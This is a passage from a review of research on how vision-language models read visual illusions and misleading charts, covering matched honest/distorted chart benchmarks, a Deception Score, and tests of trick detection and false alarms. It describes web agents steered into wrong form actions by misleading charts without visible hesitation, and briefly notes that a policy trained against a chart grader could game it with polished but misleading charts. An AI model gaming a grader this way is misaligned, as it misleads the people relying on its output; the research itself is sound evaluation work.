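A model can get as many answers right as people do but miss different items, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that it sees as they do. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared the mistakes that models and people make. They tested how 45 models, 23 of them commercial, group what they see, as a chart reader does when taking all the blue dots to be one series. The models picked the odd one out from three colours and from three photographed objects, counted the colour series in a scatter plot, and named objects from black silhouettes.

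The basic score for human-likeness is how often a model's answer matches the usual human answer. In the two odd-one-out tasks that is also the accuracy score, because the human choice is the only standard of correctness. Silhouettes are different, since a silhouette of a truck is a truck whatever people call it. For that task Athreya and Malladi also calculated whether each model failed on the same images as ten human observers:

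κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means the model and a person are both right or both wrong about an image. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, that is 16 points above 68% out of a possible 32, so κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A κ of zero means the model's errors are unrelated to the person's.

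More accurate models were not always more human-like. The people named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) reached a κ of 0.489, the average between two people. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.5% against 77.5%), but its κ was lower (0.319 against 0.589).

The paper's title overstates the result, though. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so the more accurate models, if anything, made slightly more human-like mistakes. Differences between individual models are also uncertain because the test had only 80 silhouettes.

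A model's similarity to humans on one task was a poor predictor of its similarity on the others. Claude Opus 4.6, the closest to humans on silhouettes, matched the human choice of odd colour 54% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31%, while always choosing the same position would have scored up to 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't count the colour series correctly in any of the 40 scatter plots. A grader with that weakness could misread a chart that contains no trick.

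In *Do Vision-Language Models See Visualizations Like Humans?*, Gyarmati, Klaffenböck and colleagues (2025) had 13 models classify scientific figures. Figures that experts found hard to classify were generally harder for the models too, but the models also failed on many that the experts found easy.

### Seeing an illusion or reciting it

Visual illusions look like a more direct test, because they produce known errors in people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look different in length. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, surrounding circles make two equal circles look different in size. Readers of bar and bubble charts judge these same properties.

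These figures are famous, and Ullman (2024) argued in *The Illusion-Illusion* that a model that gives the human answer may be matching the picture to similar ones in its training data, which come with explanations. To test this, Ullman changed ten illusions so that they no longer fooled anyone, for example by giving the Müller-Lyer arrows plainly different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision still treated most of the altered figures as illusions, and they also reported illusions in some of the simple control images.

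Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, ran a similar test and checked the figures with 52 people. They asked what each figure was actually like and how it appeared. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got both answers right for 75% of the genuine illusions, against 62.5% for people. But on altered versions of the figures it had got right, it scored 14%, while people scored 100%. Claude 3.5 fell from 61% on the genuine illusions to zero on the altered versions.

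Some later models have the same problem. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) redrew 27 illusions so that the correct answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the originals to 4.5% on the altered versions. The same changes to figures without the illusion-producing parts lowered its accuracy less, from 96.6% to 52.2%. So some of the drop on the illusions comes from difficulty seeing the changes, and memory of the famous figures probably explains much of the rest. On the size illusions, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on the altered figures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike GPT-5, did slightly better on the altered figures than on the originals.

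Two studies from November 2026 used new stimuli to try to rule out the possibility that models were reciting memorized answers. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions. Each illusion came in a normal version, a version with the misleading parts reversed, and a control without them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking on and off, answered questions about every image at eight levels of instruction. The first level gave a false hint. Later levels asked "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is actually longer?", then named the illusion, and the last stated the true answer.

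The word "actually" in a question greatly changed the models' answers. When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When asked how the picture looked, the models gave the illusion answer far more often, including 71% to 89% of the time when the prompt had already stated the truth.

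Those percentages are inflated, because a prompt such as "the lines are equal, even so, which looks longer?" encourages the model to pick one. Watanabe therefore also measured how many of the answers that named a side named the one favoured by the illusion. Reversing the misleading parts of a two-sided illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer, moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always says "top" would score 50%. Sonnet with thinking scored 85%.

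This is good evidence that the answers depended on the image, but weaker evidence that the models perceive the figure as people do, because a model could recognise the figure in either version and apply a learned rule about which arrowheads make a line look longer. Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. For five of the 25 illusions, models also gave the illusion answer to the harmless controls, as Ullman's objection predicts.

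It's also debatable whether these answers are errors, because someone who knows the lines are equal can truthfully say that one looks longer. It matters more for grading that the same model could give the right answer or the illusion answer about the same picture, depending on the question. People similarly typed in the correct values of two bars, then rated the difference by its appearance. Asking a grader whether a figure is "convincing" seems closer to asking how it looks than what it actually shows.

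### An illusion the models did not know

The second study, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026), used a figure that models are unlikely to have read about. A short sloping line sits inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right edge. Viewers say which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot, but 131 people chose, on average, the 4.65th from the top, and only six got it right. Five models averaged between 4.3 and 8.0 and answered correctly in two of 299 trials. In a separate check, four models failed to name the figure in any of 80 attempts, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classical illusions every time.

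That makes it unlikely that the models were reciting this particular illusion from memory. But the evidence that they reproduce the human bias is much weaker than it sounds. Watanabe and colleagues stress that all five models erred in the same direction as people, but the correct dot was at the top of the column, so no other direction was possible. A model that couldn't do the task and guessed near the middle would err in the same direction.

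When asked for the dot's number counting from the top and then from the bottom, some models seem to have favoured a number rather than a place. There were 11 dots, so the two numbers for a single dot should add up to 12. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 5.2 on average from the top and 5.4 from the bottom, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 4 from either end. GPT-5.5 Instant was more consistent, at 8.0 from the top and 2.5 from the bottom, but its dot was much further down than the one people chose.

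The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple formula for recovering a fact from a network's internal numbers, on the part of Qwen2.5-VL-32B that processes images. The probe recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees and the correct dot to within 0.7 of a dot. The model's own answers were off by 4 to 6 dots, so the line's direction was available inside the model but didn't determine the answer.

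Watanabe and colleagues then looked for where the answer went wrong by checking which digit each of the language model's 64 layers favoured. The correct digit, 1, led in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a spread of digits centred on 5. They interpret this as a late override of a correct judgement. However, 1 was the right answer in every trial, so a general leaning towards the digit 1 in the middle layers could produce much the same pattern. They recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle of the column. Giving the model the correct answer changed its responses, but naming the illusion or asking it to rely only on the geometry had little effect.

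### Where chart reading breaks down

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it answers, using 768 scatter plots rather than a single picture. Each plot had between 1 and 16 points on numbered axes. Three open models had to count the points, give their coordinates, find the highest or lowest, and calculate distances and averages. All three counted perfectly when there was one point and miscounted every time there were 16.

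In work presented at the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 meeting, Tartaglini and colleagues then looked for the step that failed. Linear probes recovered the position of every point from each model's vision component. Probes on the language component were less accurate, and in LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy dropped sharply. Two of the models improved substantially when the researchers supplied the true coordinates, so they could do much of the arithmetic. The failure seems to occur when information passes from the vision component to the language component.

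This diagnosis has limits. A probe learns from correct answers, so its success proves that the information is present but not that the model can use it. The three models are also small by current standards, and fine-tuning raised their scores to between 78% and 86%. Supplying coordinates made the models worse at judging overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated.

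Poor transfer of values from a model's vision part to its language part can't easily explain the truncated-axis results from Tonglet and colleagues, since one of the models they tested had written out most of the values correctly. A model can therefore lose the values before they reach the language part, or have them available and base its answer on something else.

### From bare shapes to labelled charts

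These tests are better at ruling out explanations than at showing that a model sees like a person. If a probe can recover a point's position, the image processor captured it. If a model's answers switch sides when the drawing is reversed, the model isn't just defaulting to "top". But similar errors can have different causes, as Qwen's bias toward the number 5 illustrates.

Predicting how a model will handle a real chart is even harder, because the best-known chart trick isn't an illusion. The Müller-Lyer lines only look different, but the bars in the home-sales chart really are different. A model with a perfect score on a perception test would still get the increase in sales wrong if it answered from the shapes of the bars, while a model that scored badly could get it right by reading the two sales figures as text, if the chart printed them.

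Most of the tests deliberately leave out printed numbers. Athreya and Malladi omitted axes and legends because their human data came from bare marks and dots, so adding labels would have made the comparison invalid. Results like theirs should be more useful for a bubble chart without value labels, where a model has no numbers to read. For most charts, it matters more how a model responds when the shapes suggest one answer and the printed numbers another. Researchers can measure that only on charts that contain both.

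## Experiments that show models an honest and a distorted version of the same chart

A model can give a wrong answer about a truncated chart for reasons unrelated to the axis, such as difficult arithmetic or small print. A matched pair controls for these problems because they affect the answers to both charts. A difference between the two answers should therefore come from the drawing.

That reasoning holds only if the trick is the sole difference between the two charts. The model must also be able to answer the question from the honest chart, because if it already gets the answer wrong, the trick can do little to lower its accuracy. Many models also give different answers to the same prompt, so some answers would change even if the two charts were identical. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence unless most of them change in the direction the trick would push them. Some of the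 most striking numbers in this literature come from comparisons that fail one of these conditions.

### Correct answers and ratings

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their first experiment had 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about honest ones. On average, the models got 26.4% of the misleading set right, about 24 percentage points less than on the honest set and close to the 25.6% expected from guessing.

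A model can score 26%, about the level of guessing, without guessing if it falls for the trick on some charts but not others. The multiple-choice questions typically offer the answer that the trick suggests, so a model that always fell for the trick would score close to zero, and one that never did could score 100%. In a smaller check, Tonglet and colleagues had three mid-sized models write out their reasoning on 30 misleading charts, and attributed 47 of the 58 wrong answers to the trick and the other 11 to faulty arithmetic.

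Only the 56 questions from CHARTOM, the test that Rho's team gave to students, came with both versions of the chart. On those pairs, the models' average accuracy fell from 48% on the honest charts to 22% on the distorted ones, and all 19 models did worse. The students' accuracy on the same pairs fell from about 75% to 34% under the stricter of the two marking rules, so accuracy dropped by a little over half in both groups.

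These averages combine types of question on which the models performed very differently. Twenty of the 56 questions require a typed number, and the models got 14% of those right on the honest charts and 12% on the distorted ones. On the eight that require ranking the slices of a pie, they got 18% right on the honest charts and 3% on the distorted ones. Subtracting both groups from the totals leaves 28 multiple-choice questions, on which accuracy fell from 81% to 35%. GPT-4o went from 26 correct answers to 8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from all 28 to 15.

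So where the models could read the honest chart, the tricks lowered their scores far more than the overall average suggests. But none of those 28 questions is about truncation. CHARTOM's truncated-axis questions all require a typed number, like the one about dog food, and the models rarely got typed numbers right from any chart, so those pairs can't show whether truncation fooled them. The other truncated charts in the experiment have no honest version to compare against. The models' average of 25.1% on truncated charts is therefore a poor measure of the axis's effect, because the score may be low largely because the questions were hard.

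Newer models score higher on both the honest and the misleading sets, but the gap has not closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the original 19 models, scored 31.9 points lower on the misleading set than on the honest one. GPT-5 scored 33.6 points lower.

The second experiment gives better evidence on truncation because a rating requires no arithmetic. The models rated Lauer and O'Brien's four chart pairs on the same scale that people had used. Tonglet and colleagues compared the two ratings in each pair using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases or the reverse.

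Truncation shifted the ratings for the bar chart (p = 0.007) and the line chart (p = 0.006). The bubble chart (p = 0.36) and the three-dimensional pie chart (p = 0.49) produced no significant shift. Overall, the models' ratings moved about as far as people's had in the original study.

Correll's team found the same pattern in people, but the evidence here is thin. Each trick had only one pair of charts, so the bubble result applies to one bubble chart. The test also treats the 19 models as independent, although five are different sizes of InternVL2.5 and probably respond similarly. Tonglet and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Finding no shift in 19 ratings doesn't show that models are immune to distorted bubbles.

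### A hundred pairs for each trick

Mahbub and colleagues ran a much larger version of the rating experiment in 2025. They took real data tables from ChartQA, a standard set of chart questions, and drew 100 matched pairs of charts for each of eight tricks. The two charts in a pair had the same colours, layout and lettering. Ten models answered a question about each chart by choosing from seven ordered options, which produced 16,000 answers. The researchers based the questions on Lauer and O'Brien's, added a neutral option, and did not hint in the prompt that a chart might mislead.

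Inverted axes significantly shifted the answers of all ten models. Changing the aspect ratio of a line chart did so for nine models, truncation for seven, scaling the radius of bubbles to the value for six, and dual axes for five.

A significant result says little about how many answers changed, but the test's z value gives a minimum. If all the changes are the same size, then

z = (increases − decreases) / √(increases + decreases).

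Changes of unequal size can raise or lower z, but z can never exceed the square root of the number of changed answers. Squaring z therefore gives the minimum number of pairs on which the answer changed. For truncation, z was 7.61 for GPT-4o (ignoring the sign), so it changed its answer on at least 58 of the 100 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the commercial models, z was 5.6, so it changed at least 31. These changes also went mostly in one direction, which random variation would not produce.

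LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternLM-7B were among the models that seemed to resist truncation. Both had a z value of 1.00, which by the same formula is exactly what one changed answer in 100 pairs would give. A model could get this result by noticing the axis and correcting for it, or by giving every bar chart the same answer. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that open models were less sensitive to truncation, but we can't tell which explanation is right without knowing whether those models could judge the honest bars.

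Gemini 2.5 Pro gave clearer evidence that it noticed a trick. Each model had to justify its answer, and Gemini mentioned the reversed axis for 79 of the 100 inverted charts, while none of the open models mentioned it for any. Gemini's answers to the inverted charts still shifted significantly.

As with people's ratings, a shift here doesn't show that the model became less accurate, because the questions had no correct answer.

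### The Deception Score

The extended version of the study, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026), addresses that problem. It introduces *VisDeception*, a benchmark of 800 matched pairs in which a program calculates the correct option for each question from the data. One pair of bar charts, one honest and one truncated, compares the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool. The revenues differ by about 15%, so option 3 of 7 is correct for both charts.

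The Deception Score measures how much further from the correct option a model lands when the chart is distorted. If G is the number of the correct option, O the model's answer to the honest chart and M its answer to the misleading one, then each pair contributes

|M − G| − |O − G|.

The score is the model's error on the distorted chart minus its error on the honest one, averaged over all the pairs. Suppose a model chooses option 4 for the honest chart of football revenues and option 6 for the truncated one. Its error is 1 on the honest chart and 3 on the truncated one, so the difference for that pair is 3 − 1 = 2. The subtraction removes the error the model would have made anyway. Scores can range from −6 to 6, and a negative score means the model did better with the distorted charts.

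The Deception Score can miss a shift that crosses the correct answer. If the model had chosen option 2 for the honest chart and option 4 for the truncated one, both errors would be 1 and the pair would contribute zero, even though truncation had moved the answer up two steps. Something like this may have happened with Gemma 3 12B. Truncation shifted its answers significantly (p = 0.03), yet its Deception Score for truncation was −0.09. Such a shift still matters for a grader, because two charts of the same data would get different marks.

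Mahbub and colleagues tested ten models, most of them new to the study. Their average Deception Score was 1.85 for inverted axes, 0.27 for distorted bubbles, 0.26 for truncation and 0.05 for dual axes. The score for inverted axes is high partly because of the scale. Reading a moderate increase as a moderate decrease counts as an error of four steps, while exaggerating a difference between two bars may count as only one or two. Comparing models on the same trick is therefore safer than comparing scores across tricks. On truncation, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.38, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were within 0.01 of zero.

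The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored exactly 0 for both truncation and dual axes. Mahbub and colleagues give no test result for either, as we'd expect if the model never changed its answer, so these zeros again need checking. With distorted bubbles it scored −0.26, meaning the exaggeration brought it closer to the correct answer. This could happen if the model underestimates areas, as people do.

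### Why the two versions disagree

The 2025 study and VisDeception share a research group, data source and statistical test, but their results conflict on two tricks. Truncation strongly swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 study but had no effect on it in VisDeception. Aspect ratio swayed nine out of ten models in the 2025 study and only one in VisDeception.

Only two models took part in both, which makes the second contrast less dramatic than it sounds:

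| Model and trick | 2025 study | VisDeception | Deception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, truncated axis | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, truncated axis | p < 0.001 | p = 0.79 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, aspect ratio | p < 0.001 | p = 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, aspect ratio | p < 0.001 | p = 0.23 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o was significantly swayed all four times, but the effects clearly shrank for both models, and GPT-4o's result for aspect ratio in VisDeception is negligible. In a test of ten models, chance alone would quite often produce one result at p = 0.03.

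The most likely explanation is that the answer options changed what the models had to do. VisDeception defines its options by quantities. In its question about the trend of a line, a "moderate" increase covers between 25% and 75% of the range of the vertical axis, and a "strong" one covers more. Stretching or squashing the chart changes how steep the line looks but not the share of the axis it covers, so a model that follows the definition can ignore the slope. Likewise, a model that reads the two football revenues can calculate a difference of 15% and choose the matching option. The 2025 study adapted Lauer and O'Brien's ratings and set no correct answer, so a model was freer to answer from its impression of the chart.

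If this is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro, like human readers, calculates correctly but rates by appearance. The explanation doesn't fully account for GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models, since truncation still shifted their answers when the options had definite meanings.

The signed-rank test could also miss an effect of aspect ratio because half of the aspect-ratio pairs in VisDeception stretch the line and half compress it. On a rising line, stretching should push answers up and compressing should push them down, so a model could fall for both and show no overall shift. The strong results in 2025 mean that answers then moved mostly in one direction. Opposite shifts don't cancel in the Deception Score, because it measures distance from the correct option. For Pixtral 12B and Qwen3-VL-4B, the score on aspect ratio was about 0.3, roughly as high as the average for truncation, although neither model's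 shift was significant. For most of the other models it was close to zero, so cancellation explains some of the non-significant results but probably not all of them.

Neither paper tests these explanations. VisDeception changed the charts as well as the questions, adding horizontal truncation and axes with a piece missing from the middle. The 2025 paper also describes its answer options as precise, so the wording may have changed less than the scoring did. Testing the same model on the same charts with both sets of options would separate the causes.

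### From a misread chart to a wrong decision

In the experiments so far, models only answered questions about a chart. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a misleading chart changes what a model does. Its benchmark, MisVisAgentBench, is for web agents, which are models that operate a browser by clicking links and filling in forms.

It has 140 pairs of tasks. In each task, the agent reads its instructions, opens a dashboard with a chart, goes to a form, chooses an action from a list and submits it. The two versions of a task have the same pages, choices and hidden scoring, and only the chart differs. One choice is correct, another is the one the misleading chart suggests, and a third is allowed by the form but doesn't settle the question. Two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students checked that the correct answer could still be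 worked out from each misleading chart.

In one task, the agent has to send the largest source of a city's water for further review. The tallest bar, for groundwater, is labeled 29.8%, while the shorter bar for surface water is labeled 41.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the labels didn't match the heights of the bars and that it would trust the numbers. In its next action it selected groundwater anyway, commenting that "Groundwater's bar is tallest", before correcting itself and submitting surface water. Li and colleagues picked this case because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

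Thirteen agents succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones, and every agent did worse with the misleading charts. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 85.0% to 54.3%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 83.6% to 36.4%. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through a different program for controlling the browser, it succeeded on 112 of the 140 honest tasks and 57 of the misleading ones, compared with 112 and 52 in the main experiment, so the drop doesn't depend on one piece of software.

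Agents that did better with honest charts weren't better at keeping their correct decisions when the charts were distorted (the correlation was −0.07). The raw drop can be misleading because it doesn't account for how many tasks an agent solved with honest charts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest drop, at 15.7 points, but it lost 37 of the 85 tasks it had solved. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 48 of 119, a slightly smaller share.

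The 13 agents succeeded with the honest chart in 1,409 cases. In 689 of these, just under half, the same agent failed with the misleading version. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the misleading chart. In 616 of them (89%), the agent took the action that the trick suggested. In another 25 it took the irrelevant action, and in 48 it ran out of steps.

Some of the 689 failures are probably ordinary inconsistency. In 67 cases an agent failed with the honest chart and succeeded with the misleading one, which a trick can't easily explain. But 67 is only about a tenth of 689, so random variation could account for only a small part of the drop.

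Li and colleagues interpret the figure of 616 as proof that misleading charts redirect agents rather than confuse them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a confused agent has a reason to avoid the irrelevant action, because it leaves the question unsettled. The trick's answer is then the only wrong choice that looks like a decision, so almost any misjudgement of the chart would lead to it. A form with several plausible wrong answers would be a better test. The fall in success from 77.4% to 43.2% doesn't have this problem.

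The agents also showed little sign of hesitating over the misleading charts, which added an average of 0.2 browser steps per task and two or more steps in only 5% of cases. A person supervising such an agent would usually see what looked like a routine decision.

Li and colleagues give no success rates for individual tricks, but the benchmark's appendix lists examples of the three that concern us most. It has 15 pairs in which the size of the marks doesn't match the data, 14 with dual axes and 12 with an unsuitable axis range, which includes axes that are too long as well as truncated ones. In one dual-axis task, an agent first selected coal, then switched to gas and submitted it, noting that the two fuels had separate axes.

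These three groups make up only 41 of the 140 pairs. In the largest group, with 34 pairs, a title or label contradicts the data, so the agent may have believed the words rather than misread the shapes. In the second largest, with 26 pairs, the misleading chart shows only a selected part of the data and the honest version restores the rest, so the two charts differ in data as well as design. The 34-point drop therefore measures how agents respond to misleading charts in general, and the effect of truncation, area distortion or dual axes alone could be larger or smaller.

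Li and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so we don't know whether a human clerk would have done better. The agents were recent when the benchmark appeared, but there are no results for newer models.

### People and models, trick by trick

Only the simpler chart questions allow a direct comparison with people. The table compares the students' accuracy on distorted charts with that of the 19 models. The last column gives the number of models, out of ten, whose answers shifted significantly within matched pairs.

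| Trick | People correct (Rho and colleagues) | Models correct (Tonglet and colleagues) | Models swayed in 2025 (Mahbub and colleagues) | Models swayed in VisDeception (Mahbub and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | 61% on bars, 59% on lines (4 charts each) | 25.1% (21 charts) | 7 | 7 |
| Area distortion | 91.5% (4 charts with pictures as bars) | 7.4% (5 charts labelled "area encoding") | 6 | 5 |
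| Dual axis | 16.1% (4 charts) | 35.5% (8 charts) | 5 | 5 |

The samples are tiny. Each human figure comes from 68 students who all saw the same four charts, so it is better evidence about the students than about the trick. The models' 7.4% is 7 correct answers out of 95, from 19 models that each saw five charts. If every model had got one more chart right, the score would have risen by 20 points. The 35.5% on dual axes is 54 correct answers out of 152.

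Truncated axes provide the best evidence that people and models share a weakness. Both rate a difference as larger when the axis is cut, and the effect on models appears in three separate sets of matched pairs. The accuracy figures can't show which group is more vulnerable, because the two groups were marked differently and given a partly different mix of questions. The students score much lower under Bharti and colleagues' stricter marking, and the models were held to an even tighter tolerance.

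The row on area has the largest contrast but is the least trustworthy. The human figure comes from the bar charts that use pictures, and Tonglet and colleagues seem to have classified them as "area encoding", where they would account for four of the five charts. If so, people and models saw much the same charts, and the comparison is fairer than the labels suggest. But the questions about these charts require a typed number, and the models got only 14% of the typed numbers in CHARTOM right even when the charts were honest. Most of the gap between 7.4% and 91.5% may therefore come from the arithmetic.

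Neither figure covers bubbles whose radius is proportional to the value. The evidence on those comes from the matched pairs, where about half of the models shifted their answers. It suggests a moderate weakness that varies a lot between models, with Deception Scores from −0.26 for Qwen3-VL-2B to 0.62 for Pixtral 12B. No human accuracy figure exists for these charts.

On dual axes the models did better than the students, and other results also suggest that the trick does them little harm. Their average Deception Score was only 0.05, and *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) found that dual axes lowered 19 models' scores by 1.4 points, whereas distortions in general lowered the models' scores by 17.2 points and people's by about 16. Models can still read such charts badly, since a model that scores 35.5% is wrong nearly two times out of three.

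Memory may also have helped the models. The students compared the tanks of two invented countries, so they had only the chart to go on. At least four of the models' eight charts came from other sources, including the widely published chart of abortions and cancer screenings. When Tonglet and colleagues asked GPT-4o 22 questions about real charts, it got half of them right without seeing the charts and 77% right with them. A model that already knows the answer can ignore a misleading axis, but it would lose that advantage on new data, which figures in new reports usually contain.

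## Tests in which the model is warned, asked to find the trick, or given the data

In most of the matched-chart experiments, models answered ordinary questions with no hint that the chart might mislead. A grader's designer can also ask the model whether the chart uses a trick, warn it to watch for one, or give it numbers to work from. So far, asking has produced many false alarms, and warnings have helped only a little. Replacing the picture with a table helps more on misleading charts, but it usually makes answers about honest charts worse.

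### Asking the model to find the trick

The first tests of this kind, in 2024, used GPT-4 and its contemporaries and are now mainly of historical interest. In one of them, by Leo Lo and Huamin Qu, four models became less accurate as the prompt listed more kinds of trick. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work and introduces a much larger test, Misviz. (Jonathan Tonglet also led the study of 19 models in the previous section.) Misviz has 2,604 real charts. About 70% of them use one to three of 12 tricks. The model gets a definition of each trick and lists the ones it finds.

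Even people find it hard to identify the tricks. The researchers hired annotators with doctorates to label many of the charts. After allowing for chance, the annotators agreed only moderately on which tricks a chart used (κ = 0.53), but more on whether it used any (κ = 0.78). Disagreement over the labels limits how high a model can score, so it accounts for part of any shortfall on Misviz.

Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues took the honest charts from a Reddit forum for beautiful charts, while many of the misleading ones came from a forum for ugly charts. A model could therefore do fairly well by telling polished charts from sloppy ones. A policy trained to get high scores from a grader would presumably draw polished charts, whether or not they were misleading.

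In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 that contained charts. Other researchers had already labelled the tweets, and exactly half were misleading. Blasilli and Angelini told each model that the chart might or might not be misleading and asked it to decide. They call this spontaneous detection, but the question itself is a strong hint, and a grader with an ordinary rubric would get less help.

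The scores here are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.231 on one version of the task and 0.211 on the other. The 16 models averaged 0.113 and 0.132, respectively.

These numbers are easier to interpret as rates. Let d be the detection rate, the share of misleading charts that a model flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of honest charts that it flags. When half the charts are misleading,

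MCC = (d − f) / √((d + f)(2 − d − f)).

The square root is never greater than 1, so d − f can't exceed the MCC. GPT-5.4 therefore flagged misleading tweets at most 23 percentage points more often than honest ones. Its accuracy was at most about 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The MCC doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A model that flags 61.5% of misleading charts and 38.5% of honest ones scores 0.23, and a model that flags 95% of misleading charts and about 80% of honest ones gets the same score. The second model would miss few misleading charts, but it would be almost useless as a filter because it flags most honest charts too.

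Blasilli and Angelini also plotted the models' explanations on a map that places similar texts close together. Explanations for honest and misleading tweets fell in a single cluster. The models apparently gave much the same reasons, such as complaints about selected countries and dates, whether or not a tweet was misleading. A fluent explanation of what is wrong with a chart is therefore poor evidence that the chart is flawed.

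But the low scores don't measure how well models spot truncated axes, because the labels cover faulty reasoning as well as faulty design. Some tweets count as misleading because the author picked convenient dates or inferred a cause from a correlation, and a model may need facts from outside the picture to recognise that. The labels are also partly subjective, and there is no human score for comparison because the visualisation experts in the study never did the detection task.

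### False alarms on corrected charts

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a better check on false alarms in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, because they tested models on misleading charts that they had repaired. They started with Misleading ChartQA, a set of computer-drawn charts that other researchers had built to test question answering. They dropped two categories that were misleading only when paired with a particular question, which left 2,855 misleading charts. They then edited the code behind some of these to remove the trick, producing 285 corrected charts.

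Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each received a list of tricks with definitions. They had to name every trick in the chart, or return an empty list if there were none. The next table shows how many tricks the models named wrongly.

| Model | Wrong names, 2,855 misleading charts | Wrong names, 285 corrected charts | Wrong names per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,291 | 250 | 0.9 |
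| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4,364 | 418 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,191 | 625 | 2.2 |

These figures count tricks rather than charts, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The 250 tricks Claude wrongly named could be one on each of 250 charts or several on each of far fewer. But all three models wrongly named about as many tricks per chart after the repair as before it.

Some of these errors are debatable. Models most often wrongly reported "small size", meaning that the chart is too small to read properly, which is partly a matter of opinion. The next most common error was reporting deceptive labelling. Claude's most frequent mistake was to report cherry-picking, which is hard to rule out from a picture alone. Gemini's second most frequent mistake on corrected charts was to report an unsuitable axis range, the category that includes truncation. That mistake matters more here, because a grader that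 made it would take marks off a chart whose axis is not misleading.

Seto and colleagues scored each response with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly named tricks by the number of different tricks in the response and the answer key combined. Each misleading chart has one trick in its key, so naming only that trick scores 1, naming it along with two others scores 1/3, and missing it scores 0. Of 57 combinations of trick and chart type, Claude's median score was at or near 1 on 21, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2 and 2 for Gemini.

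Claude was also the model most likely to miss a trick. Its median score was 0 on 20 combinations, compared with 17 for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Gemini. Gemini named more tricks, so it identified the right one more often but also named more that weren't there. Which model detects tricks better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and using the Jaccard index settles this by penalising long lists.

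The models did better than average at identifying reversed axes and marks out of proportion to the data, and worse than average at identifying unsuitable axis ranges. GPT-5.2 was relatively good at axis ranges and Claude relatively bad. The published data had no dual-axis charts, so the test doesn't cover them.

All three models did well on a separate test of ordinary chart reading, though Claude scored lowest, partly because the automatic marking rejected its long answers. Seto and colleagues conclude that recent models read charts better than the average person. So a model can read charts well and still be unable to judge whether a chart is fair.

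### Why the share of honest charts matters

Detection studies differ widely in the share of honest charts they include. When that share is small, a poor detector can look good, because a program that called every chart misleading would be wrong only about the honest ones. For example, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues report that Das and Mueller (2026) found a prompt with which leading models detected tricks very accurately. But only 20% of the charts in that test were honest.

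| Test | Charts | Honest charts | Accuracy of calling every chart misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Qu | 150 | 16% | 84% |
| Das and Mueller | 450 | 20% | 80% |
| Misviz (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues) | 2,604 | 31% | 69% |
| Blasilli and Angelini | 2,336 | 50% | 50% |
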